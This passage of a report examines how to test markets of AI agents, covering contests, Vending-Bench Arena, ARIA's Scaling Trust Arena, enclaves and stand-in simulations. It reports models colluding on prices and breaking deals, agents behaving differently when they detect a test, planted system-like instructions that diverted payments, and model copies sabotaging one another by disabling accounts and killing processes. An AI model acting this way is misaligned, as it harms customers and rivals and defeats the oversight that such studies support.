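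These scores are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because Gemma 2 was small even for its time and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. The contest is better evidence about scaffolds, because agents with the same model still performed differently. An automated comparison of the entrants' code with the logs also found that some agents did not follow the strategies their entrants had written, so reading an agent's scaffold is a poor substitute for running the agent.

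The contest produced a ranking, which is less useful to the electricity retailer than the full results of the individual match-ups. A tester would need those results to predict a market. The main ranking used Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, as in chess. A single rating can't show that vendor A's agent works well with B's and badly with C's. Smith and colleagues tried several other ranking methods and got the same top three each time, so the winners don't seem to be an accident of the method.

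### Rival models in Vending-Bench Arena

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a single-agent test from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers (some of whom try to cheat it) and paying daily fees. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena puts several such businesses in competition.

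Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in this way, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026). The models could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices when they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

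Vending-Bench Arena lasts long enough for agents to make a deal and then break it. A slide from a talk by Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists both the Arena and the single-agent test at about 2,000 turns, and every other test at 175 or fewer. A short negotiation like the one over electricity prices would probably end before either side had a reason to break the deal.

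The result is strong evidence that current models can try to fix prices without a human suggesting it, and that such a pact can be unstable, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen among real shops. Three sellers with a private email channel are well placed to collude, and a vendor's scaffold might block such messages or forbid such deals. Each model's average balance also depends on the two rivals it faced, so a model that did well by undercutting a cartel might do worse in a market without one.

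### The Scaling Trust Arena

Andon Labs is also helping to build the Scaling Trust Arena, with BT6 and Amodo Design. The Arena is part of a £49.8 million ARIA programme for tools that let agents deal securely with others they have no reason to trust. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's outline of the programme, leaves making agents more intelligent and more faithful to their users largely to industry, and concentrates on how agents negotiate with and verify one another. The Arena is therefore more likely to produce evidence about leaks and fraud than about how many households will switch retailer.

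ARIA published the proposed rules in March 2026, while it was looking for a partner. Entrants host their own agents, although ARIA may offer them credit towards outside hosting. They can build the agents however they like, and ARIA does not impose a single communication protocol. A vendor can therefore take part without handing over its model, scaffold or instructions.

Self-hosting limits what the operator can do. The operator cannot freeze a version of vendor A's agent and run it again a year later, or easily check that it is the version vendor A sells. The operator also cannot make unlimited copies, so recreating the town of 1,000 households would require vendor A to run 500 agents, presumably at its own expense. ARIA does not promise entrants equal computing power either, which makes the contest less fair but perhaps more lifelike, since companies in real markets have unequal computing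 budgets.

ARIA proposes separate scores for utility (how well an agent completes its tasks) and security (how well it keeps to its security policies). An agent that refuses to talk to anyone leaks no secrets but is useless. Suppose one agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 and leaks private data in 20 of them, while another completes 60 and leaks data in one. Which is better depends on how much harm a leak would do, and a single combined score would hide that tradeoff. ARIA would also track how much each agent spends and how well it performs across different challenges.

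One challenge under consideration would give two agents a private list each. They would earn points for finding the items on both lists, and lose points if either learned anything else about the other's list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection solves this problem, but the instructions would not mention it. The challenge would test whether agents can discover that they need such a technique and use it correctly.

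Some entrants will be red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their security policies. ARIA also plans to run its own red team and a baseline agent. The red teams bring in hostile counterparties like those that agents already meet on Moltbook. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that an agent is secure, because the attackers may have lacked skill or determination.

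A contest with prizes and invited attackers is itself a target. ARIA expects attempts to break out of the sandbox, flood the leaderboard with fake identities, knock the service offline and steal other entrants' strategies or code. Preventing theft is difficult because red teams are supposed to extract some secrets. They may extract the family's limit of 30 cents, which the operator invented for the challenge, but not vendor A's bargaining instructions. A language model may read both in the same text, so an attacker who persuades it to repeat one may get the other. Self-hosting keeps the agent's files off the operator's machines but cannot stop the agent from revealing their contents in conversation, so vendors with valuable secrets may want further technical protection.

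ARIA set aside about £10 million for the Arena over three years. It provisionally planned to award £250,000 a quarter, split among the active challenges, and a grand prize of £1 million each season. It aimed to release a first public version between July and September 2026 and to launch fully in October. The launch has since slipped to early 2027.

The design has also changed since March, when the plan was to start with digital challenges and add robots and other hardware later. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page now describes a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA has released an initial specification and is asking for comments, so the March rules on hosting, scoring and prizes may still change.

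### Absent vendors and invented users

A shared testbed cannot make vendors take part. The most likely entrants are vendors that expect to do well, have little to hide or need publicity. If vendor C stays away from the test of paired households, the remaining 800 households will appear to agree 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in the full market. The operator might report the higher figure with no sign that it is wrong, because every agent in the test was real.

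An open contest may also attract teams that build an agent specially for it. ARIA wants entrants from anywhere and with a wide range of skills, which should produce many ideas for attacking and defending agents, but the winner could be an agent that no household uses. A contest also usually admits one entry per team, while in a real market one vendor may supply half the agents. The operator can correct for this difference only if it knows each vendor's market share.

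Missing agents are less of a problem for Vending-Bench Arena because a tester can pay to use the leading models without waiting for their makers to enter. A finished product is harder to include without its vendor's help. When an agent is missing, the operator can run the test without it, report results for a range of assumptions about it, or use a substitute and accept the resulting error. Test reports should at least state what share of the real market the entrants represent, if known.

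A shared testbed would lack real users even if every vendor took part. A household's real agent might have a year of messages in its memory and a half-finished complaint to the current retailer. Vendors can seldom share such private data, so the testbed's operator writes a family's preferences and gives them to the agent at the start of the session.

Invented users can distort the outcome even when each one is believable. If the operator gives all 1,000 agents the same short instruction, they will probably act more alike than they would in real homes. If it assigns each household random preferences independently, the agents may act less alike than in real homes, since real families see the same news and often accept the same default settings. Either choice changes the chance of a rush of new customers, even if the average household is realistic. An operator could test several plausible mixes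 of instructions and see how much the number of households that switch changes.

The physical Arena should help a little. If its agents sell real products, some of the people they deal with may behave like ordinary customers, making odd requests and changing their minds in ways that are hard to script. But running a small shop at a UK test site is still very different from handling a thousand families' electricity accounts.

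### Agents tuned to the contest

Entrants adjust their agents to whatever the contest rewards. Several Concordia teams told the organisers that their agents had scored much better on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which used new ones. Smith and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting, where the agents learned the details of the practice scenarios rather than a skill that carried over to new ones. A contest that used the same scenarios for practice and evaluation would have missed this problem and given those agents misleadingly high scores.

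ARIA intends to add or retire challenges every quarter, and its planned measure of performance across challenges should expose an agent that has mastered only one. But ARIA also wants to see progress over time, which frequent changes make harder. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 in spring and 0.5 on a new challenge in summer. It may have been tuned to the old challenge, or the new one may be harder. A fixed baseline agent can help distinguish these explanations. If the baseline scores 0.4 both times, tuning is the likelier explanation, and if it drops from 0.4 to 0.25, the new challenge is probably harder. ARIA already plans to enter a baseline agent, so it would only have to keep one version unchanged.

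Even with new challenges, a contest encourages each team to find out how well an agent can perform, while the electricity retailer needs to know how the agents in people's homes will perform on an ordinary day, with their usual instructions and the vendor's latest release. An agent tuned to win prizes might bargain harder, check prices more often or spend more on computing than the product does. For a forecast, the operator should ask vendors to enter the product as sold, and might do better to pay them a fixed fee than to reward high scores.

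### Agents that behave differently under test

A language model can sometimes detect from its input that it is being tested. It may then behave more carefully, or more recklessly if it treats the situation as having no real consequences. Test environments contain many clues, such as the name Fruitville for the place where the Concordia merchants haggled, or a simulated bank with no customers except the agents under test. An agent that would reveal a family's budget to a real retailer might keep it secret from an obviously fictional one.

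A vendor can also deliberately enter a more cautious version of its agent than the one it sells. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. This is easier to do when vendors host their own agents, because the testbed operator sees only what arrives through the interface. The operator could check for it by running unannounced sessions with the public version of the product, where its terms allow them.

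Publishing transcripts is another partial remedy. ARIA wants anyone to be able to read the Arena's results and transcripts "at some point". Outsiders could then look for remarks about being tested, check the scores, and notice if an agent's style differs from the product they know. But an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. As Feng and colleagues note, most agent frameworks show tool calls and replies but not the model's internal reasoning, so the most revealing remarks may be missing from the transcript.

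Publication can also expose entrants' strategies to rivals, which gives companies another reason to stay away. If vendor A's agent always makes its last concession on the eighth turn, a rival can learn that from a few dozen transcripts, and other teams can use the same transcripts to tune their agents. Waiting several months to publish would protect a strategy that changes quickly, but would do little for one that vendor A has built into a product and intends to keep.

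An operator can measure some of the effect of an artificial setting by running the same negotiation twice, once with play money and made-up place names and once with realistic documents, names and delays. If an agent leaks the family's limit in 2 per cent of the artificial sessions and 6 per cent of the realistic ones, the artificial version understates the leak rate threefold. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

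The physical Arena will go beyond realistic documents by using at least some real goods and payments, so an agent could not safely assume that its actions had no consequences, even if it knew it was in a contest. The vendor would still know which version of the agent it had entered.

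## Running real agents without revealing what is inside them

A vendor can join a test without handing over its agent's instructions, its customers' data or a model that belongs to another company by supplying a sealed agent, which testers can run but not inspect. The vendor can keep the agent on its own machines, load it into protected hardware that hides its contents even from the hardware's owner, or give testers a file they can run but not read.

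### Keeping agents on their vendors' machines

Suppose the electricity regulator coordinates a test of the 1,000 household agents. Before the test, each vendor copies its agents, along with the families' meter readings, budgets and instructions, and disconnects the copies from real accounts so that nobody's contract changes. The regulator sends every vendor the opening prices and the time on a simulated clock, then announces the price cut. Vendor A runs its 500 agents and sends back 500 actions without the families' names. Vendors B and C do the same with theirs. The regulator counts the switches, works out how the retailers would change their prices, and sends out the new prices to start the next round.

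The main advantage over an open contest is that these are the agents people use, with their real memories and instructions, so the regulator doesn't have to invent a thousand families.

An agent's actions still reveal something about the family it acts for, such as a preference for green tariffs if it rejects every offer without one. Vendor A could report only totals, such as 212 switches to one retailer. Totals are enough if the agents affect each other only through prices. If they also bargain with each other, the regulator has to deliver every message, and some messages will contain private details.

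The regulator also has to trust the vendors not to enter specially cautious agents or make up their numbers. After a real price cut, it can check for this by comparing the share of A's households that switched with the share A reported when the regulator tested a similar cut.

### The Bank of England's rehearsal of a market shock

The Bank of England (2024) ran a similar exercise with financial firms in place of agents. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses responded to the same imaginary crisis, which lasted ten working days. A geopolitical shock pushed up interest rates, bond prices fell and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank gave the firms a day-by-day story and figures for about 40 market variables.

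In the first round, each firm used its own models and its real financial position on 31 October 2023 to work out its losses and how it would respond. The firms sent their answers to the Bank, which added them up, estimated what firms that weren't taking part would do, and looked for cases where firms had wrong expectations of each other. The combined response was worse for some markets than the Bank had assumed in the original scenario. For the second round, the Bank therefore increased the shock to corporate bonds and made short-term borrowing harder, then asked the firms whether they would change their plans.

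The exercise exposed a conflict between firms' plans that no firm could have found alone. Non-bank firms faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or other assets to cover possible losses. Many planned to raise extra money through repo, a kind of short-term loan secured on bonds, but banks generally did not plan to increase their lending at the start of such a crisis. The Bank also found that sales of sterling corporate bonds could far exceed purchases, while the market for UK government bonds would roughly balance.

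The Bank considers the results more useful for understanding how firms interact than for predicting the size of a real crisis. The results also go out of date quickly. For example, hedge funds were net lenders in the government bond repo market in October 2023 but became large net borrowers during 2024.

The exercise took 17 months, from June 2023 to November 2024. First-round answers were not due until January 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*. Even so, other exercises have followed. Banque de France (2026) drew on the British exercise and a French one for a report to the G7. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) has 46 voluntary participants, and its final report is due in 2027.

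Two rounds would be too few for an agent market with strong feedback. If each switch leads on average to G further switches, k rounds capture a share 1 − Gᵏ of the eventual total. Two rounds capture 75 per cent when G is 0.5 but only 19 per cent when G is 0.9, and the regulator would then need 22 rounds to reach 90 per cent. That many rounds would be impractical for firms that need weeks to answer, but vendors' computers could answer in seconds or minutes. Using copied agents would also avoid another weakness of the Bank's exercise, because they make the actual decisions, whereas firms reported what they expected to do.

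### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a protected area of a computer. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Phones use enclaves to protect the data that unlocks them, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. Cloud companies rent out larger ones.

A vendor needs to know what software an enclave is running before sending its agent there. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor can check this from outside, through a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. As the enclave starts up, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The enclave then uses the key to sign a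 report containing the hashes.

The vendor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that no one can pass off an old report as new. It then compares the hashes with those of software it has already inspected. If all three checks pass, the vendor encrypts its agent so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and sends it.

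For the electricity market, the regulator would load the simulated market into an enclave. The three vendors would each check the report before sending in their agents and the families' data. The agents would interact inside the enclave, and the software would release only the number of switches. The enclave would destroy its memory key when it shut down.

A matching hash shows that the software is the version the vendor expected, but someone still has to read the code to check that it doesn't copy secrets out. Vendors may not want rivals to read their scaffolds. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each party black out parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

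Enclaves could also show whether a vendor has entered the same agent that it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes publishing the hash of a tested model next to its test result. Customers would use the model in another enclave, which would stop if the model's hash didn't match the published one. If the hash also covered the scaffold, a vendor could not pass the test with a cautious agent and then sell a bolder one. But the vendor would have to run its whole service in enclaves and repeat the test after every update.

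### What the enclave trials achieved

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial that the non-profit, which develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, both the model and the data were public, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

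In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested it with unpublished safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. The evaluators never saw the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and Google never saw the prompts or the answers.

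Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who suspected Google of wanting to see the prompts would still have had to rely on it.

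Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues' 2025 prototype produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the graphics chip. If 1,000 household agents each made 12 decisions of 2,000 tokens, one run of the market would cost about $1,400 on the prototype and $29 on the graphics chip.

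Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have closed most of that gap. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of speed on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a loss of 11.5 to 20.2 per cent when the chip handles many requests at once. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work for a confidential-computing company, but their figures for standard settings do not favour the technology.

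Legal agreements and code review now take more time than the computation on the chips. Trask and colleagues found that they were the main bottleneck, and that this would get worse with more vendors. If three vendors each review the others' code, they need six reviews. Ten vendors would need 90, or only ten if they all trusted a single reviewer.

Neither trial involved agents interacting with each other, and such interaction would raise further problems. An agent often needs the web, but an enclave protects secrets partly by blocking outgoing traffic. The testers would have to build copies of the websites and services inside the enclave, as VERA did with email and payments. If vendor B rents its model from another company, that company would have to put its model in the enclave too.

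Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack, including ones that infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as its timing. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make the result more trustworthy, because an attacker would have to falsify it on every machine. But it would also make the agent easier to steal, because breaking into any one machine would be enough. Like self-hosting, an enclave cannot stop an agent from leaking its instructions in conversation.

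### Sealed files and the electricity grid

With sealed executables, testers first publish an interface that lists the inputs each agent will receive and the outputs it may return. Each vendor converts its agent into a file that computers can run but people can't easily read, and sends it with instructions for connecting it. The testers load all the files into one simulation, pass each agent its inputs at every step and collect its outputs. They can repeat the test without involving the vendors.

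Because the file leaves the vendor's control, a determined tester could try to reverse-engineer it. For an agent built on a leading model, the file would have to include the model's weights, and few companies would risk releasing those. Sealed files are more practical when the vendor needs to hide only its scaffold and the testers can connect that scaffold to a public or rented model.

Electrical engineers have used this method for years. High-voltage direct-current lines carry power over long distances, for example from offshore wind farms, and converters at each end connect them to the alternating-current grid. Each converter's control software reacts to changes in the grid, including those caused by other converters, so two converters that work well separately can disturb each other. *Interoperability in HVDC systems based on partially open software*, from CIGRE, an international association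 of grid engineers, notes that usually only the vendor can inspect or change this software.

Grid operators can simulate such equipment, or the plants connected to it, with two kinds of model. According to workshop slides from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a generic model has a fixed, visible structure, and the user only fills in the settings. It suits studies of large systems. The manufacturer's own model can have any structure, and its contents are hidden. The generic model is easier to obtain and understand, but the *June 24 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) from ESIG, an association of energy engineers, warns that it can give developers false confidence that a plant meets the grid's rules.

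Combining manufacturers' models can reveal compatibility problems between their equipment. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Rault and colleagues, 2018) combined detailed models from three vendors in five direct-current networks. Of the more than 1,000 realistic scenarios run, 15 per cent showed genuine compatibility problems.

InterOPERA, an EU-funded project that runs from January 2023 to April 2027, is turning this approach into a standard process. Its members include four makers of direct-current equipment, eight grid operators, two turbine makers and three wind-farm developers, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The project expects companies to share generic models for early planning and detailed ones for later safety checks, according to CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC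 grids*. *InterOPERA Enabling Interoperability of Multi‑Terminal Multi‑Vendor HVDC Grids* (Cardozo, 2025) describes detailed models that are open except for agreed parts, which the vendor supplies as compiled files.

*Testing models and physical C&P replicas prior to interaction studies* (Bonnet, Bakhshi-Jafarabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results from tests with seven vendors, which supplied their control software as compiled files. Laboratories at the French grid operator RTE and the Dutch university TU Delft loaded the files into two simulation programs without numerical conflicts. The vendors also supplied physical copies of their control equipment, which have to run in real time. The copies worked one vendor at a time, but limits on the size of the simulation's time steps delayed attempts to combine vendors.

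A manufacturer's model can still be wrong, as a grid disturbance in Odessa, Texas, showed in 2022. It involved plants with a total capacity of about 1,700 megawatts that connect to the grid through power electronics, as solar farms do. Shattuck's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that none of the plants' models, simple or detailed, could reproduce how the plant had responded to the disturbance. According to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), major events since 2016 have caused unexpected losses totaling more than 15,000 megawatts, which planning studies failed to predict.

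Shattuck, then an engineer at NERC, considered it essential to record the settings that each plant actually uses. Many owners can't easily do this. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* found that owners did not keep this information up to date and relied on manufacturers and consultants for it. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7 per cent of owners submitted both a generic and a manufacturer's model, so grid operators could seldom compare the two. Vendor B could make the same mistake by supplying its real agent on factory settings when most families have changed them.

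### How agents differ from grid equipment

The grid projects show that rival companies can agree on an interface, exchange sealed software and find faults that appear only when their products interact. Language-model agents are harder to test this way, partly because their outputs are random. Reid and colleagues note that even small changes in the wording of a prompt can also affect them. Converter software normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers need only one run per scenario, but agents need many. If the true chance of more than 500 households switching is 13 per cent, a test with 100 runs will typically give an estimate between 6 and 20 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between 11 and 15 per cent.

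Agents also change more often than converters. Grid models go out of date even though a converter can run for years with few software changes. ESIG blames this partly on rules that can delay a plant's connection if its developer updates the model. An agent's vendor may change its scaffold every week and its model every few months. If a joint test took 17 months, like the Bank of England's, hardly anyone would still be using the tested agents by the end. Testers should therefore make it easy to replace one agent and rerun the test without asking every other vendor to reapprove it.

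The most important difference between a converter and an agent is the range of actions each can take. A converter receives measurements and returns control signals, and the interface can list them all. A household agent might switch retailers, but it might also complain to the regulator, ask another agent for advice or try to negotiate a group discount. If the interface allows only "stay", "switch" and "ask for a quote", the test will miss any trouble that other actions cause. If it allows everything, the testers have to decide how the simulated world responds to actions they didn't foresee. Physics determines the response in a grid, but nothing equivalent exists for a market. The Bank of England relied on its staff to interpret firms' answers and the Concordia Contest used its Game Master program, but both approaches add another source of error.

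### Tracing failures, repeating tests and waiting for vendors

Suppose that in one run 640 households switch and the retailer runs short of power. The log shows that vendor B's agents switched first, but the reason could lie in their model, their scaffold or the families' instructions, all of which are hidden. The regulator can still experiment by sending the same agents a reworded announcement of the same price, or delaying the news by ten minutes, to see whether the rush to switch disappears.

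The regulator can also replace one vendor's agents with simple ones that follow a fixed rule. But if the failure occurs only with a particular combination of vendors, the regulator may have to try many combinations. If each vendor's agents can be either real or replaced, there are eight combinations with three vendors and more than a million with 20. Each replacement also adds substitution error.

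Vendor B could investigate much faster, because it can see inside its own agents. The regulator could send it the exact messages its agents received and ask what caused the rush. The Bank of England did something similar when it asked firms to explain their decisions and met them to discuss the results. This works less well if the vendor would have to admit a fault and could lose customers or be fined for it. An independent investigator with confidential access could help, although some vendors would refuse.

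Repeating a test is hardest when vendors host their own agents. If the number of switches rises from 300 to 450 between March and June, the cause may be chance, a new scaffold, a new model or a change in the families' data. Vendors can at least report the version they used and start each run from the same saved memories. Enclaves and sealed files make it easier to confirm that nothing has changed, but they don't remove randomness. They also can't preserve a rented model that runs elsewhere, which its owner may withdraw.

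A joint simulation also runs only as fast as its slowest participant. Suppose vendor A's agent answers in two seconds, B's in five and C's in 60. A simulation with 12 rounds, repeated 200 times in sequence, would take 40 hours. If C's agent were as fast as B's, it would take just over three. Breakdowns add to the delay. If each of 20 vendors' systems works on 95 per cent of days, and they fail independently, all 20 will be working on only 36 per cent of days.

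Contracts can delay a test even longer. By mid-2024, 18 months into InterOPERA, its members were on the fourth version of their cooperation agreement and had one task force for patent risks and another for governance. A coordinator could start with the vendors that have signed and add the others later, but the missing agents would distort the early results, as they do in an open contest.

During a run, the coordinator can set a deadline and assume that a household stays with its retailer if its agent misses the deadline. That is realistic if the agent would be as slow in real life, but not if the test causes the delay. When a retailer offers a discount to the first 100 households that apply, an enclave that slows one vendor's agents by 15 per cent could change which households get it.

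## Stand-ins built from public models and standard reference agents

A tester can build the whole population alone, without waiting for vendors and their lawyers to agree. The tester rents access to several vendors' models, writes the scaffolds, invents the users and runs every agent in the tester's own environment. This is the most common method today. For the electricity market, a tester might run 500 households on GPT, 300 on Claude and 200 on Gemini, give each one a budget and a preferred tariff, and announce the price cut the same afternoon. The tester can then rerun the market with one thing changed. But the stand-ins share at most a model with the real agents. The tester has to guess the real agents' scaffolds, instructions and memories, and the families they serve.

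### Microsoft's marketplace of stand-ins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which agents act for both customers and businesses. The agents run as separate programs and communicate through a central server, which accepts only requests to register, list the available actions, or take an action. The five actions are searching for businesses, sending a text message, sending an order proposal with items and prices, paying, and fetching new messages. Only customers' agents search and pay, and only businesses' agents make proposals. Agents look up the list of actions while they run, so researchers can later add actions such as refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents.

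The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, in one market for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. A customer's agent did not know which businesses had the amenities or what they charged, and had to find out by asking. The researchers scored each purchase as

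utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the customer gets every item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a plate of tacos costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so a customer who pays $9 at a restaurant with the right seating gains $11. A customer who pays $8 at a restaurant without that seating loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

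Bansal and colleagues ran each market five times on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open-weight ones. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare fell with a more realistic search, in which agents wrote their own queries and paged through the results, but the commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never checks the amenities.

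Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered welfare by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some planted text that looked like a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was partly swayed by a fake emergency alert about competitors. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the cheating business. A tester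 who used GPT-4o to stand in for a vendor that uses Claude would therefore have predicted widespread fraud that the real agents would have resisted.

Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever accepted the third, so a business in such a market gains more from a faster agent than from better food. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was 4.5-fold (60 per cent against 13) in their mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

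Every model showed this bias toward the first reply, and the researchers suspect a deep limitation in how language models handle offers that arrive one after another. But every model also ran in the same kind of simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The scaffold could be the cause, and testing more models in it would not reveal that. A commercial shopping agent might have a rule to collect three quotes before paying, which might remove the advantage of replying first. The paper also reports results one model at a time, so they don't show what happens when one vendor's shopping agent meets another vendor's sales agent.

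### Separating the model from the character

Testers who mix models have to decide which model runs each simulated user. If every thrifty household runs on GPT and every green one on Claude, testers can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the households' traits or from the models. Roytburg and Ippolito, whose simulated social network was described earlier, solved this by rotating the models. They divided a pool of characters into equal groups, gave each group a model, ran the network, then reassigned the models among the groups and ran it again.

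Suppose character P attracts 12 comments per post on model X and 8 on model Y, while character Q attracts 11 and 7. Changing the model changes the figure by 4, and changing the character changes it by 1. The squared deviations of the four numbers from their average of 9.5 add up to 17. The model accounts for 16 of that, or 94 per cent of the variation, and the character accounts for the remaining 1.

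The real study had 214 runs of 20 to 40 agents. The characters came from Moltbook, and each consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts. Five open-weight models of similar size, each from a different company, took turns playing them. At every step, a random 30 per cent of the agents read a feed of posts and could write a post or a comment. To keep any model from dominating through volume alone, the simulator temporarily barred its agents from posting if they had posted far more than the others.

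OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted more comments than any other model in 94 per cent of the runs that included it. The same character received 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Mistral's Magistral Small. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the character 8.6 per cent. With three models the figures were 15.6 and 7.0 per cent, and with four they were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent, as reported earlier.

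The four-model runs left out Google's Gemma, but that does not seem to explain the rise. Without the runs that included Gemma, the model's share still rises, from 8.1 to 18.9 to 31.7 per cent. But the level depends heavily on which models take part. Excluding Magistral raises the two-model figure to 25.2 per cent, and excluding GLM-4 lowers it to 2.3 per cent.

A character description evidently does little to disguise the model behind it. A simple classifier that looked only at wording identified the model behind a text 92 per cent of the time, and the character 33 per cent of the time. A tester therefore can't make one vendor's model imitate another's well by describing the other product in the prompt, at least not with a description this thin. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for what the agents wrote, the model's identity added almost nothing to the prediction of comments. This is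 encouraging for testers who want to fit a substitute to a product's recorded behaviour, because a substitute that writes the same things should attract the same response.

### What one vendor can learn alone

A vendor can run large populations of its own agents without anyone else's permission and read their reasoning as well as their actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several such experiments with several generations of Claude.

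Many of the failures came from agents doing the same thing. When 30 agents started building a game at once, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Agents that shared a job queue but couldn't coordinate flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale prices. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

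In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and with no information about the others. The copies mistook one another for saboteurs. Some disabled the others' accounts or wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes, and some disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

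For a vendor with half the market, this evidence is useful and fairly realistic. Vendor A could find that its own 500 household agents all rush to the same retailer, and fix that without help from B or C. The experiments are less informative about the whole market. Copies of one model can match prices easily because they reason alike, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol soon broke the price agreement it had proposed to two other vendors' models in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and "presumably, won't all be Claudes".

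### The same models in mixed company

To find out whether a model behaves differently alongside other models, a tester has to run it both with copies of itself and in a mixed group. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the agent software company Emergence AI, did this with five copies of a small town. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and ran for 15 days. Agents had to earn energy to survive and could propose laws and vote on them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception.

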